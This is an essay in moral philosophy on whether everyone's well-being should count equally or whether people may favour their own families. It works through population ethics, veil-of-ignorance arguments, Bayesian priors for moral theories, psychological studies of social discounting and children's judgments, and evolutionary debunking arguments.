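Suppose 10 people would exist in world A, each with a well-being of 100, and 1,000 people would exist in world B, each with a well-being of 2. If the chooser is certain to exist and has an equal chance of being anyone in the world she picks, her expected well-being is 100 in A and 2 in B. She picks A, which is also better on the average view, because that view ranks populations by their average well-being. But suppose she has an equal chance of being any of 1,000 possible people, only 10 of whom will exist if she picks A. If we count never existing as 0, her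 expected well-being is (10 × 100)/1,000 = 1 in A and still 2 in B. She now picks B, which is also better on the total view, because B contains 2,000 units of well-being and A contains 1,000.

The total view leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. However many people have excellent lives, a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better. If a well-being of 2 seems too high for a life barely worth living, we can lower it to 0.02 and raise the population of B to 100,000, and the total is still 2,000.

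The average view arguably fits the veil better, because anyone who is choosing must exist and never existing isn't a misfortune that could happen to her. But the average view has consequences that are at least as hard to accept. It implies that a world with one person at 101 is better than world A. It can also imply that creating people who will suffer terribly is an improvement. If ten people live at −100, adding 990 people at −50 makes the world better on this view, because the average rises to −50.5. Cases like these give a utilitarian good reason to prefer the total view, but the veil doesn't.

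Other views avoid the repugnant conclusion but have different problems. One is critical-level utilitarianism, described in Beckstead (2013), which subtracts a fixed amount from each person's well-being before adding up. If the amount is 1.5, A is worth 10 × (100 − 1.5) = 985 and B is worth 1,000 × (2 − 1.5) = 500, so A is better. But adding 100 people at a level of 1, whose lives are worth living, lowers the value of the world by 50, while adding one person at −40 lowers it by only 41.5. The view therefore implies that if we had to do one or the other, it would be better to create the person in misery.

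On the usual person-affecting views, which Beckstead also discusses, nobody loses anything by not being created, so the absence of 990 people from world A is no reason to prefer B. This matches what many people think about having children. But if nobody can gain by being created, it is hard to explain why it would be bad to create someone whose whole life would be agony. Beckstead concludes that these views face extreme difficulties.

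In 2008 the philosopher Michael Huemer defended the repugnant conclusion by adapting an argument of Parfit's that doesn't rely on a veil of ignorance. In world A, ten people each have a well-being of 100. Raising them to 101 and adding 990 people at 0.5 seems to be an improvement, since the original ten are better off and the others have lives worth living. World B, where all 1,000 people are at 2, has more total well-being than this enlarged world (2,000 units against 1,505) and is perfectly equal. So B is better than the enlarged world, and therefore better than A. People who find this incredible have to reject one of the steps. On the average view, the first step fails because average well-being falls from 100 to about 1.5, but it is odd to call a change worse when it benefits everyone who was already there and gives the added people lives worth living.

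### Observers who disagree

Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, divided Harsanyi's argument for equal weights into two steps, from impartiality to ignorance of who you are, and from ignorance to equal chances of being anyone. He thought neither step was logically compelling and the second was especially easy to attack. If the equal chances describe what an ignorant person should believe, they depend on Laplace's principle. If they express a moral demand to treat people equally, Harsanyi has assumed the equal weights he wanted to derive.

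Mongin therefore kept the assumption of ignorance but dropped the assumption of equal chances. Many Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, think that a rational person may start with any probabilities consistent with one another. In that case, an observer's probability of being each person becomes the weight she gives that person. An observer who thinks she is more likely to be the third person than either of the others may prefer policy Q to policy P. She is as ignorant and rational as someone who starts with equal chances, but her answer isn't utilitarian.

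Even equal chances would not make all observers agree, because they also have to compare one person's life with another's. Harsanyi thought that anyone who fully understood what causes people's tastes would make the same comparison. Mongin answered with a slightly altered fable by La Fontaine, in which a rich, worried banker and a poor, light-hearted shoemaker each prefer the other's life. They may both understand the two lives perfectly, and even agree about how well each satisfies the person living it, but still disagree about which they would choose. So without both equal chances and shared preferences, each observer may end up with her own weighted sum.

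Another way to represent ignorance is to consider every possible set of probabilities instead of choosing one. *The ignorant observer* does this and finds that, under its strictest conditions, the observer ranks societies by a mixture of Harsanyi's average and the position of the worst-off person, which was Rawls's concern. Suppose policy P has an average of 6 and a minimum of 0, while policy Q gives everyone 5. If the average makes up 90% of the mixture, P scores 5.4 and ranks above Q. If it makes up 80%, P scores 4.8 and ranks below Q. Impartiality doesn't determine the mixture, so it can't settle the disagreement between Harsanyi and Rawls.

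Kenneth Arrow and Harsanyi thought that Rawls's refusal to assign probabilities was irrational, and that he should have treated the chances as equal. Steuwer thinks this misunderstands Rawls, who designed the choice behind the veil to fit our considered judgments about justice. For example, Rawls wanted principles that people could live with once they learned their place in society, and that would let them keep their self-respect. This is a reasonable defense of his refusal, but it also means that Rawls built moral ideas into the veil, as Harsanyi did.

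Weithman raises a practical difficulty for Buchak's use of equal chances. To compare principles for a whole society, her choosers would have to know how many people would be in each social class under each principle. For average utilitarianism, this would mean knowing what wages would persuade enough people to become firefighters and teachers, how much leisure people would give up for more pay, and how much they would envy one another. Weithman doubts that anyone could predict all this.

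Buchak supposes we discovered that a certain arrangement always puts 60% of people in the upper class. Knowing this wouldn't help anyone favour herself, so Buchak sees no reason to hide it from people choosing behind the veil of ignorance. Weithman replies that the veil has purposes besides preventing favouritism. Class sizes depend on features of a particular society, such as how much bargaining power its workers have, and those features may themselves be unjust. If we take such features into account when choosing our basic principles of justice, we can't use the principles to criticize those features.

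This is a strong reply when the task is to choose principles for a whole society, as it was for Rawls. It is weaker against a utilitarian who wants to compare two fully described outcomes, such as P and Q. Weithman accepts that Buchak's approach may suit narrower questions, such as how to distribute scarce medical resources.

### Which theory should be the default

"Prior" can also mean the moral view a person should hold until someone gives her a reason to change it. Utilitarians and their critics both say their own view is prior in this sense. Sidgwick and Godwin thought that anyone who treats two people differently must give a reason. Critics answer that people already have families and friends when they begin to think about morality, so anyone who wants them to stop favoring these people must give the reason.

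The critic is right that a sensible person doesn't give up a belief just because she can't prove it. But that standard would also have let a slave owner in 1750 keep his beliefs until someone proved him wrong to his satisfaction. Sidgwick's rule doesn't settle the matter either, since a mother can offer parenthood as her reason for favoring her child.

If we begin by giving every theory the same probability, the problem of the list returns, because a theory's share depends on how we divide the theories, which has nothing to do with which one is true. If the theories are utilitarianism, egoism and partialism, each gets one third. If we divide partialism into three theories, which give one's own child 2, 5 and 20 times the weight of a stranger, utilitarianism gets one fifth. If we then divide utilitarianism into the average view and the total view, its share goes back up to one third.

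Utilitarians can appeal to simplicity instead, because they give everyone the same weight, while partialists need at least one more weight and an explanation of who gets it. This is a fair point against an elaborate partialism, but egoism is just as simple as utilitarianism, since an egoist gives himself a weight of 1 and everyone else a weight of 0. The theory that nothing matters is simpler still. So utilitarians need another reason to prefer equal concern to these theories, such as the thought that a stranger's pain is as real as one's own.

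### Moral judgments as data

Beckstead explains more precisely how a prior should work in ethics by comparing moral theorizing to curve-fitting. A scientist can always draw a curve through every measurement on a graph, but because measurements contain errors, that curve will usually predict the next measurement worse than a smoother one would. Statisticians call this overfitting. Beckstead treats judgments about particular cases as the measurements and moral theories as the curves. How much we should believe a theory then depends on how plausible it was beforehand, multiplied by how likely we would be to make the judgments we do if it were true. The more error we expect in the judgments, the more we should rely on the prior.

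Suppose someone starts out thinking that a theory of equal weight is three times as likely as a partialist one. In each of five cases, it then seems to her that a parent may put their own child first, as the partialist theory predicts and the other denies. If each judgment has a 90% chance of being right, whichever theory is true, it multiplies the odds of partialism by 0.9/0.1 = 9. The table shows the factor by which all five judgments together multiply those odds. Partialism becomes the more likely theory wherever that factor is above 3.

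| Chance that each judgment is right | If errors are independent | If one bias affects all five alike |
|---|---|---|
| **90%** | 59,049 | 9 |
| **70%** | 69 | 2.3 |
| **55%** | 2.7 | 1.2 |

The judgments overwhelm the prior if they are fairly reliable and independent, but not if they are little better than guesses. The right-hand column matters most for this dispute, because a single bias in favour of one's own family could produce all five judgments, and then they would be no better evidence than one. At 70% reliability, this is enough to put the theory of equal weight back in the lead.

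Beckstead thinks that moral judgments contain a lot of error. People in the past accepted practices that now seem absurd, psychologists have found that irrelevant factors influence our judgments, and philosophers have shown that many common convictions contradict one another. He recommends judging a theory by how it does across a wide range of cases rather than rejecting it because of a few counterexamples. He would also give less weight to how well a theory fits our intuitions, and more to background theory, basic hunches and perhaps simplicity. *A summary of Nicholas Beckstead's writing on Bayesian Ethics* notes that he gives the same advice when we suspect a judgment is biased but don't know the direction or size of the bias. He expects a theory of population ethics to be mostly "damage control", since no theory will satisfy all our convictions.

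This helps a utilitarian who faces a long list of counterexamples, but it doesn't give her the prior she needs. Beckstead says our judgments about general principles are also less reliable than most people believe, and "Everyone's well-being matters equally" is one of those principles. If we are to rely more on our basic hunches, a mother whose hunch is that her child comes first can start from odds of three to one against that principle.

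Huemer proposes giving most weight to abstract, formal judgments, such as that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Emotion, culture and self-interest are less likely to distort these than our reactions to vivid cases. He also distrusts our reactions to enormous populations, because we are bad at imagining large numbers. These points are a good reason to take his argument for the repugnant conclusion seriously. They are less useful against partialism, because a purely formal principle doesn't determine whether a mother should count her own child for more. "Equal amounts of well-being matter equally" is abstract, but it isn't neutral on the point that partialists dispute.

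In *Moral Overfitting*, Powers is more cautious about what to do with suspect judgments. Powers agrees that philosophers risk adding a new condition to a theory for each new case, as they often do with runaway trolleys. One of Powers's examples is Kant, who held that we must treat every person as an end but also accepted that husbands were superior to wives. Kant's principle doesn't mention sex, so fitting it to the opinions of his time would require adding an exception for husbands. That exception would be awkward, which is a sign that the opinions were wrong.

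But nobody can check a moral theory the way a weather forecaster can check her model by looking at the sky. Powers would therefore use simplicity only to break ties between otherwise equally good theories. Powers also thinks discarding all our judgments about cases would be too extreme, because we would have very little left to test a theory against.

Some forms of partialism look overfitted. A philosopher who doubled the weight of friends, gave cousins a little less, and then made an exception for rich cousins would be adjusting the theory to fit each intuition. The view that certain valuable relationships give us additional reasons to help is harder to accuse of overfitting, because this single idea covers parents, friends and comrades and excludes people who merely share a skin colour. The judgments behind it also all favour partiality, so a utilitarian who rejects them can't treat them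 as unrelated errors. She has to claim that one bias produced most of them, which requires evidence about how people form such judgments.

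## What psychology has found about how moral concern forms

A utilitarian who blames a single bias for most judgments in favour of one's own family is making a claim about psychology, and so is a critic who says that people start with attachments and have to learn any wider concern. Psychologists have tested parts of both claims by having people share money, asking children who has to help whom, and asking adults whom they would want as a friend. Most adults they have studied favour the people close to them, but young children often say that everyone has to help everyone.

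### How generosity falls with distance

Jones and Rachlin measured partiality with money in *Social Discounting* (2006). In tasks of this kind, people imagine a list of the 100 people closest to them, with their closest friend or relative at number 1 and someone they barely know at number 100. They then make choices that reveal how much money they would give up so that a particular person on the list could have $75. The amount falls with distance along a curve called a hyperbola:

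v = V / (1 + kN)

*N* is the recipient's place on the list, *v* is what the giver would forgo for that recipient, *V* is what she would forgo if distance made no difference, and *k* is how quickly her generosity falls as *N* rises. If *k* is 0.05, she would forgo half of *V* for the twentieth person, because *V* is divided by 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2. She would forgo 95% of *V* for the closest person and 17% for the hundredth.

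That rate is realistic. *Social Discounting under Risk* reports a *k* of 0.044 for choices without risk. *What Makes You Generous?* found the same rate among Chinese participants who grew up in the countryside and a rate of 0.074 among those who grew up in cities. Generosity falls to half at *N* = 1/*k*, which is about the 23rd person for the rural group and the 13th or 14th for the urban group.

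Suppose the mother choosing between her child and two strangers weighed people like this, with *k* at 0.05, her child at number 1 and both strangers at number 100. Her child's 10 units would count as 9.5, and the strangers' 16 as 2.7. She would give her child nearly six times the weight of a stranger, though anything above 1.6 times would be enough to put him first. But the task measures what people will do with their own money, and someone can keep the money while believing she ought to share it.

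The results also depend on what is at stake. In *Social discounting of pain*, participants chose whether they or another person would suffer pain, and each was equally often the one facing the worse pain. Someone who cared equally about both would choose pain for the other person half the time. Participants chose it 40% of the time when the other person was the one closest to them, 50% for the fifth closest and 57% for the 45th. So they gave the closest person's pain more weight than their own, and a distant acquaintance's pain only slightly less. Concern for other people's pain seems to extend to more distant people than generosity with money does.

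### People who gave a kidney to a stranger

A few people discount strangers much less. Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues (2023), in *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations*, gave the money task to 58 ordinary adults and 217 people who had made an unusual sacrifice or taken an unusual risk for others. People who had given a kidney to a stranger discounted at about a quarter of the ordinary adults' rate (the logarithm of *k* was 1.33 lower). Liver donors, aid workers and people who had given a kidney to someone they chose also discounted less than the ordinary adults. Bone marrow donors and people who had risked their lives in rescues didn't clearly differ from the ordinary adults.

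If the ordinary rate is 0.05, the donors' rate is about 0.013, and the formula gives these weights:

| Place on the list | Ordinary rate (k = 0.05) | Kidney donor's rate (k = 0.013) |
|---|---|---|
| **1st** | 95% | 99% |
| **5th** | 80% | 94% |
| **20th** | 50% | 79% |
| **100th** | 17% | 43% |

A strict utilitarian would have a *k* of zero. A mother with the donor's rate would give her child about 2.3 times the weight of a stranger, so she would help him over the two strangers but not over three. Even these extraordinary altruists seem closer to mild partiality than to Godwin's strict impartiality.

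An earlier study of kidney donors gave a similar result. Its first author, Kruti Vekaria, said that the donors don't see strangers as any closer to them than other people do and "just value strangers differently" (Georgetown University, 2017). Her colleague Abigail Marsh said that donors will sacrifice as much for the hundredth person on their list as the average person will for the twentieth (Georgetown University, 2017). On the hyperbolic formula, that makes their discount rate a fifth of the average.

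Neither study separates impartiality from unselfishness, because in both the giver's own money is at stake. A mother might give away everything she has and still put her son before any stranger. In *Close relationship partners of impartial altruists do not report diminished relationship quality*, Amormino, Kagel and colleagues separated the two by having people divide money between two others. A participant might choose between $145 for her closest friend or relative and $75 each for that person and someone more distant. The researchers paid out 10% of one randomly chosen decision. The 59 kidney donors were more likely than the 71 controls to choose the even split, at their closest friend's or relative's expense. They were also more impartial in 26 of 28 comparisons between other pairs of people.

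So some people come fairly close to equal concern and make real sacrifices to act on it. The donors were older and richer than the controls, though the researchers adjusted for both. They had all donated before taking part, so the experiment can't show whether they had always cared this much about strangers or came to do so later.

### Whom children think people have to help

If partiality came first and wider concern had to be learned, young children should think that people owe help mainly to their family and friends. *How development and culture shape intuitions about prosocial obligations* (Marshall, Gollwitzer and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 1,140 children and adults in two studies, the second of which covered five societies. The children, aged about 5 to 10, heard stories in which a child had fallen over or was hungry, and the child's parent, a friend or a stranger was there.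 The children then said whether that person had to help.

The youngest children generally said that parents, friends and strangers all had to help. *When development constricts our moral circle* (Marshall, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), a review of this research, reports that older children in the United States and Germany thought that only the parents had to help. In India and Japan, older children generally still thought that friends and strangers had to help too, and in Uganda they were even more likely to think so than younger children. Children in no country began by excusing bystanders and later decided that they had to help.

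In *Does Distance Matter?*, Marshall and Wilks (2024) told roughly 400 American children and adults about pairs of strangers who lived either within walking distance of each other or a plane journey apart. The experimenter pointed out that people can help someone far away by sending money, then asked whether one stranger would have to help the other. The table gives the estimated chance of a "yes".

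| Who answered | Study 1: near | Study 1: far | Study 2: near | Study 2: far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Younger children (about 6)** | 41% | 26% | 65% | 53% |
| **Older children (about 8)** | 16% | 3% | 45% | 12% |
| **Adults** | 5% | 1% | 15% | 4% |

The younger children were by far the most likely to say that a stranger had to help. In each study, the difference between their answers about near and far was small enough to be due to chance, but it became clear when Marshall and Wilks pooled the two studies. Adults mostly did not think that strangers had to help each other, even when they lived close by. In explaining their answers, younger children tended to mention how sad or badly hurt the person was, while older children more often said things like "everyone gets to choose what they want to do".

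Young children do sometimes take group membership into account when judging who has to help whom. In the second study, Marshall and Wilks divided the strangers into two invented groups, the Prembalts and the Strizzers, with different shirts, food and games. The younger children had a 67% chance of saying that someone had to help a member of the same group, and a 43% chance for a member of the other group. Group membership affected their judgments more reliably than physical distance did.

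These findings count against the idea that people begin by thinking they owe help only to their own, but they don't show that children begin with equal concern. The questions about parents, friends and strangers didn't make anyone choose whom to help, and a partialist can agree that a stranger has to help a hungry child. She disagrees with the utilitarian only when helping one person means passing over another. The children were also at least five, so they had already loved particular people for years. According to the 2025 review, even infants recognize that people who are close to each other are more likely to respond to each other's distress. Mencius could be right that care begins in the family, even if the belief that everyone must help appears early too.

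Marshall and colleagues suggest several reasons why children's views might narrow as they get older. Parents and teachers often tell small children to be kind to everyone and teach them the exceptions later. Young children may also not realize that time and money are limited, so that helping one person can mean not helping another. If the first explanation is right, young children are repeating a lesson, and we learn little about human nature from their answers. If the second is right, partialists can say that older children have understood something the younger ones missed. Utilitarians can reply that limited time and money are a reason to choose carefully whom to help, but not a reason to choose one's own family.

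The evidence on how children behave is less clear than the evidence on their judgments. The review found that in some studies children become choosier with age about whom they help, and in others less choosy. *At 4.5 but not 5.5 years, children favor kin* reports that the younger children favoured relatives when the stakes were moderately high and the older ones didn't. This is the opposite of the trend in judgments.

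In *The Expanding Circle*, Peter Singer argued that evolution can explain much of morality but struggles to explain a duty to help strangers. He thought we recognize that duty by using reason to see that strangers are like us. Commenting later on Marshall's studies of children's judgments, Singer wrote that children "certainly seem to think" strangers have a duty to help one another. This is encouraging for his conclusion but raises a problem for his explanation, because if six-year-olds already believe in this duty, then either the belief takes very little reasoning or people can hold it without reasoning their way to it.

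### Children, dogs and people

Universal utilitarianism counts animals too, and researchers have asked children to choose between animals and people. Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021), in *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, told 207 American children aged 5 to 9 and 222 adults that two boats were sinking and that they could save only one. The boats held different numbers of people, dogs or pigs, and participants could also say that they couldn't decide.

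| Choice | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| **One person or one dog** | 35% person, 28% dog | 85% person, 8% dog |
| **One person or one pig** | 57% person, 18% pig | 93% person, 3% pig |
| **One person or 100 dogs** | 71% dogs | 61% person |

The pattern remained when the researchers left out children who had saved ten plates rather than a person, so the children weren't just picking the larger number. They also didn't credit dogs with more intelligence or feeling than adults did. In a second study, the researchers asked 61 children and 64 adults what a man who always does the right thing would do, and got similar answers.

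Later studies in Poland and Spain found the same difference between children and adults. *Becoming Speciesist* (Caviola, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) presented 122 Americans and 185 Spaniards with a story about magical snow that had made some people and monkeys very clever and others much less so, while all of them could feel pain equally. Children were less likely than adults to save a person over an equally clever monkey. The American adults also tended to save a clever person over a less clever one, but the American children showed no such preference, which put them closer to equal concern in that choice.

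Attachment still mattered in the first boat study, where children who were regularly around dogs leaned towards saving the dogs, while those who weren't leaned towards saving the people. This fits Chappell's suggestion that we care more about others as we get to know them, though families may also be more likely to get a dog if their child already loves dogs. Wilks and colleagues suspect that many children would save a boat with their mother on it rather than any number of animals, but they didn't test this comparison, which is the one a partialist would most want to see.

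The boat studies suggest that people learn much of the adult priority for human beings, but they don't show whether that priority is right. If moral beliefs were more trustworthy before society changed them, we ought to hesitate between saving a person and saving a dog. If they became more trustworthy as people grew older, we ought to excuse strangers from helping a hungry child, as older American children do. Hardly anyone would accept both conclusions, so we need reasons that don't depend on when beliefs appear to decide which changes are improvements. We also need such reasons to judge partiality towards one's family, although some philosophers think its evolutionary history gives us a special reason to distrust it.

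### What varies between cultures

In 2019, Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues searched ethnographic records from 60 societies for moral judgments about seven kinds of cooperative behaviour, including helping relatives, helping one's group and returning favours. When the records contained a judgment, it was almost always favourable. This is good evidence that people everywhere value loyalty to family. But a society can praise people for helping relatives without thinking relatives should come before strangers. Helping strangers also wasn't one of the seven behaviours, so the survey doesn't show how widely people value a broader concern.

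Experiments with money suggest that cultures differ in how much they favour family. In *Cross-cultural study of kinship premium and social discounting of generosity*, Liu, Derrington and colleagues (2023) asked 51 Chinese and 51 French students to divide about €100, or the same amount in yuan, between themselves and real people they knew. The researchers paid out one randomly chosen decision at a tenth of its value. Both groups gave less to people who were more socially distant. The Chinese students gave more to family members than the French students did, but the two groups were equally generous to everyone else. Earlier comparisons of Asian and Western students had mixed results, and a sample of about a hundred students is too small to support strong conclusions about whole cultures.

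People within a culture differ too. *People Who Identify with All of Humanity*, a set of four studies in China published in 2026, found that participants cared most about family and close friends, less about fellow citizens, still less about foreigners and stigmatized groups, and least about people such as murderers. The gap in concern between the inner and outer groups was smaller for those who identified with humanity as a whole. Graham and colleagues (2017) think most people may feel that we should both care more for those close to us and extend our concern as far as we can, but differ in how they balance the two.

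Political views affect that balance. Waytz, Iyer and colleagues (2019), in *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle*, report seven studies in which American liberals tended towards broader concern and conservatives towards concern for smaller, better-defined groups. One result became famous because people misunderstood it. In the study that produced it, which the blogger levon003 (2024) describes, 131 Americans divided a fixed supply of "moral units" among 16 categories and, in a separate task, marked how far their moral circle extended. The categories ran from immediate family (1) through all mammals (10) to all things in existence (16).

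A heat map of the second task shows conservatives clustering near the centre and liberals further out. Under the task's instructions, each circle included all the smaller ones, so someone who chose "all mammals" had also included her mother. The map doesn't show how much she cared about anyone inside the circle. Know Your Meme's *Moral Circles Heatmap* traces how people on social media misread the map as showing that liberals care more about trees and rocks than about their families.

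The first task measured how people divided their concern, but because it gave them a fixed number of units, anyone who gave more to animals had to give less to people. Concern doesn't always work this way. A parent who has a second child doesn't usually love the first one half as much. The researcher Law told PsyPost that the earlier tasks assumed concern spreads outward step by step, which made them poorly suited to detecting whether people care about distant others at the expense of close ones. Law's newer study let people arrange their moral circles independently, so that such a trade-off could appear if it existed, and PsyPost presents the result as showing that the viral map gets liberals wrong. The 2019 map doesn't support Vance's claim that much of the far left has reversed the order of love.

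### Whether impartial people make good friends

Many people admire those who help strangers, but not when someone closer goes without as a result. McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2020) give the example of Peter Singer, who helped his own mother when he could have helped strangers instead. They suggest that people would have condemned him for neglecting a duty to his family if he had gone on helping strangers. Jim Everett and others have studied how people judge characters who choose strangers over those close to them. According to Amormino and colleagues' summary, people see someone who helps a distant person instead of a less needy friend or relative as less warm, less moral and less trustworthy, and would be less keen to have them as a friend.

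The exception is people who lean toward impartiality themselves, who don't consider impartial helpers worse friends. *The Effect of Impartial Beneficence on Bystander Cooperation Behavior* similarly reports that participants who didn't value impartial helping saw impartial helpers as less warm and cooperated with them less. Participants who did value it saw them as more competent and cooperated with them as much as with anyone else.

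These experiments used imaginary characters, but Amormino and colleagues also surveyed the friends and relatives of real kidney donors. Each donor and each control nominated the person closest to them, and that person filled in a questionnaire about the relationship. The people nominated by donors gave slightly lower ratings than those nominated by controls, both for affection and for how well the relationship worked, which included how much the two helped and trusted each other. These differences were well within what chance could produce. The data were about four times as likely if there was no real difference in affection as if there was one, and nearly three times as likely if there was no real difference in how well the relationship worked. This is modest evidence that impartial people can have good close relationships. It is weakened by the way people were chosen, because a donor whose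 impartiality had driven a friend away would have nominated somebody else. The people donors nominated were also unusually generous to strangers, so perhaps impartial people do best with friends who share their values.

Even if people distrust impartial friends, that doesn't make impartiality wrong. I may want a friend who puts me first because it benefits me, just as I want a lawyer who does, and my preference doesn't reflect what the people my friend passes over would want. A utilitarian can also agree that trust is valuable and recommend Juan's devotion to Linda for that reason. It would be a bigger problem for her if people distrusted utilitarians because they expected them to do harm.

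The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale helps separate these two worries. People rate how far they agree with nine statements and receive two scores. One measures impartial beneficence, or promoting everyone's good even at personal sacrifice, and the other measures instrumental harm, or willingness to hurt some people in order to help others. Universal utilitarianism requires both, but a person can accept one and reject the other. Maria, who gave away most of her income, would score high on the first, and the sheriff who framed an innocent man would score high on the second. Earlier research found that kidney donors stand out for their impartial beneficence. So researchers learn little about how much people care for strangers if they only ask whether people would kill one person to save five.

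High scores don't always go with impartial behaviour. Among the 59 donors in Amormino and colleagues' study, neither score predicted how evenly they split money between a close friend or relative and someone more distant. The best predictor was how generously they shared their own money. If nearly all the donors valued impartial beneficence highly, the differences between them may have been too small for the scale to detect. But the result also suggests that people can treat others impartially without being persuaded by a theory.

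### Judgments made behind a veil

Huang, Greene and Bazerman tested whether an argument for impartiality can change people's judgments. Their paper, *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, reports seven experiments, four of them preregistered, with 6,261 participants in total. Participants first considered a dilemma from behind a veil of ignorance, then judged an ordinary version of it.

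People who had done this exercise made more utilitarian choices in a classic philosophical dilemma, a medical dilemma and a policy decision about self-driving cars. They were also more likely to choose the more effective of two charities when the choice involved real money. The researchers found that the effect could not be explained by sticking to an initial answer, thinking about probabilities or simply taking someone else's perspective, so it seems to come from thinking impartially.

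This is good evidence that the veil can influence people who have never read Harsanyi, but not that it improves their moral judgments. As in Taurek's case, someone with an equal chance of being anyone affected will want to save the larger group. The experiments show that many people carry this preference over into their moral judgments, but not that imagining equal chances is the right place to start.

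None of these four dilemmas requires parents to pass over their own child, so the experiments don't show whether the veil would change a mother's mind about putting her child first.

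## Whether the evolutionary origin of a moral belief discredits it

A utilitarian who rejects the common judgment that parents should put their own children first has to explain why so many people make it. Many utilitarians point to evolution. People who fed and defended their own children left more descendants than people who didn't, and their descendants inherited the tendency. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, because it tries to discredit a belief by tracing it to a process that doesn't track the truth. It runs as follows:

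1. People believe that parents should put their own children first largely because natural selection favoured a tendency to care for one's own children.
2. Natural selection would have favoured that tendency whether or not the belief was true.
3. If people would find a belief convincing whether or not it was true, the fact that they find it convincing is no evidence for it.
4. So unless there is other evidence for the belief, nobody is justified in holding it.

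Even if the argument succeeds, the belief may still be true. If a stopped clock shows four, I have no good reason to think it is four o'clock, but it may be. In the earlier calculation based on Beckstead's method, a debunked judgment would multiply the odds by 1. Someone who started out thinking equal weight three times as likely as partialism would still think so after hearing any number of such judgments, but the argument doesn't determine what odds to start with.

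### Street's dilemma

The best-known version of the argument, in Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), would discredit far more than partiality. Its target is realism about value, the view that some things are good or right independently of all our attitudes, including those we would have after careful reflection. Street lists six judgments that people make in nearly every culture, including that we owe more to our own children than to complete strangers, that we should repay good treatment, and that we have reason to do what helps us survive. She then reverses each one. Hardly anyone believes that we owe more to strangers than to our own children, or that we should repay kindness with harm, and creatures who did would soon have died out.

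According to Street, animals inherit something more basic than complete moral beliefs, such as the pull a bird may feel towards feeding its chicks, or a chimpanzee towards helping another that has groomed it. Human beings later learned to put such feelings into words and to question them. She makes her argument conditional on an evolutionary story whose details she calls speculative.

A realist has to explain how this history relates to the truth about value. If it doesn't, it would be an astonishing coincidence if our beliefs were mostly true, as if a boat left to the wind and tides happened to arrive in Bermuda. The realist can say instead that natural selection favoured ancestors who grasped the truth. But there is a simpler explanation, which is that parents who care for their children have more surviving children, whether or not there are moral truths to grasp. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing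 Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the main objections to the idea that our moral attitudes track moral facts are flawed, but most realists have looked for a different reply. Street concludes that we should give up realism.

If her argument works against all moral beliefs, it doesn't help utilitarians, because anyone who uses it to reject the belief that parents should favour their children must also reject the belief that strangers matter.

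### Why equal concern might survive

Utilitarians need an argument that discredits partiality without also discrediting their own principle. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) tried to provide one in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*. They wanted to resolve Sidgwick's conflict between self-interest and universal benevolence, the principle that each person's good matters equally. A person who acts on this principle will sometimes sacrifice her own interests, and her children's, for strangers who will never repay her. Natural selection should have worked against belief in this principle, so de Lazari-Radek and Singer think people must have reached it by reasoning.

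They suggest that the ability to reason comes as a package. It evolved because it solved practical problems, but it also lets creatures do advanced physics and, on this view, recognize moral truths that don't help them survive. Darwin had remarked that if people lived like hive bees, mothers would think it a duty to kill their fertile daughters. Sidgwick answered that such examples cast doubt on particular moral rules, not on the abstract principle behind utilitarianism. If that principle is a truth of reason, we should expect reasoning creatures with very different histories to arrive at it.

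Crisp (2016) reports in *Rossian Pluralism, Egoism, and Pleasure* that de Lazari-Radek and Singer set three conditions for an intuition to be as reliable as possible. It must result from careful reflection, other careful thinkers must agree with it, and it must have no plausible explanation as the product of evolution or some other process that doesn't track the truth.

Their evidence of agreement is weak. They cite Jewish, Christian, Confucian, Hindu and Buddhist thinkers, but Crisp objects that they are counting ideas such as the Golden Rule, which demand much less than utilitarianism does. A mother who puts her own child first can still follow the Golden Rule, since she is happy for others to put their own children first. Mencius, one of the most influential Confucians, attacked Mozi's doctrine of impartial care.

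The condition about explanations is also hard to satisfy. Hauskeller (2015), in *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics*, points out that if belief in universal benevolence is a by-product of a useful ability, we have already explained the belief without supposing it true. Such by-products can mislead us, as when our skill at recognizing faces makes us see faces in clouds. De Lazari-Radek and Singer can reply that advanced mathematics is a by-product too, and nobody distrusts it for that reason. But mathematicians can prove their theorems and check one another's proofs, whereas Sidgwick thought we had to see directly that his principle is true.

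Even if universal benevolence survives the evolutionary objection, other principles might too. De Lazari-Radek and Singer concede that other strictly impartial views may do equally well, and prioritarianism is an obvious candidate. The belief that a sheriff must not frame an innocent outsider, even to protect his own town, doesn't obviously help people spread their genes either. If Nagel is right, showing that everyone's good is equally important would still not answer the mother's question.

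### Two brothers or eight cousins

The biologist J. B. S. Haldane joked that he wouldn't lay down his life for one brother, but would for two brothers or eight cousins. A person shares on average half of his genes with a full brother and an eighth with a first cousin, so in each case the loss to his genes equals the gain. The general rule is that a tendency to help relatives spreads when *rB* > *C*, where *r* is the relatedness, *B* is the benefit to the relative, and *C* is the loss to the helper.

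Crisp uses this to defend egoism. We should expect evolution to produce concern for relatives, together with some bias towards oneself. An egoist who cared only about his own well-being might see no reason to endure the pain and trouble of raising children, so evolution explains his principle no better than it explains universal benevolence. Both principles extend a natural concern further than natural selection would.

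In their reply, *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism* (2016), Singer and de Lazari-Radek grant that evolution wouldn't select for egoism, but deny that the two principles are equally far from what it would select for. Looking after oneself usually helps one to have and raise children, while sacrificing oneself for strangers usually doesn't. They seem right about which way of life would leave more descendants. But the egoist's distinctive claim is that nobody else's good gives him any reason to act, and the usefulness of looking after oneself doesn't explain why anyone would believe that.

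Crisp also thinks that a belief can be justified whatever its origin. If he learned that he believes 7 + 5 = 12 because his ancestors had to share out food, he would still believe it. Singer and de Lazari-Radek reply that bad arithmetic would have harmed those ancestors, whereas false moral beliefs might have served them just as well as true ones. This is a good reply, but it makes their own position harder to defend. Like Sidgwick, they think some principles are self-evident, meaning that properly understanding them is enough to justify believing them. If that holds whatever a belief's origin, then anyone who finds egoism self-evident, as Sidgwick did, is justified in believing it. If it doesn't, then seeing that universal benevolence is true isn't enough to justify believing it either.

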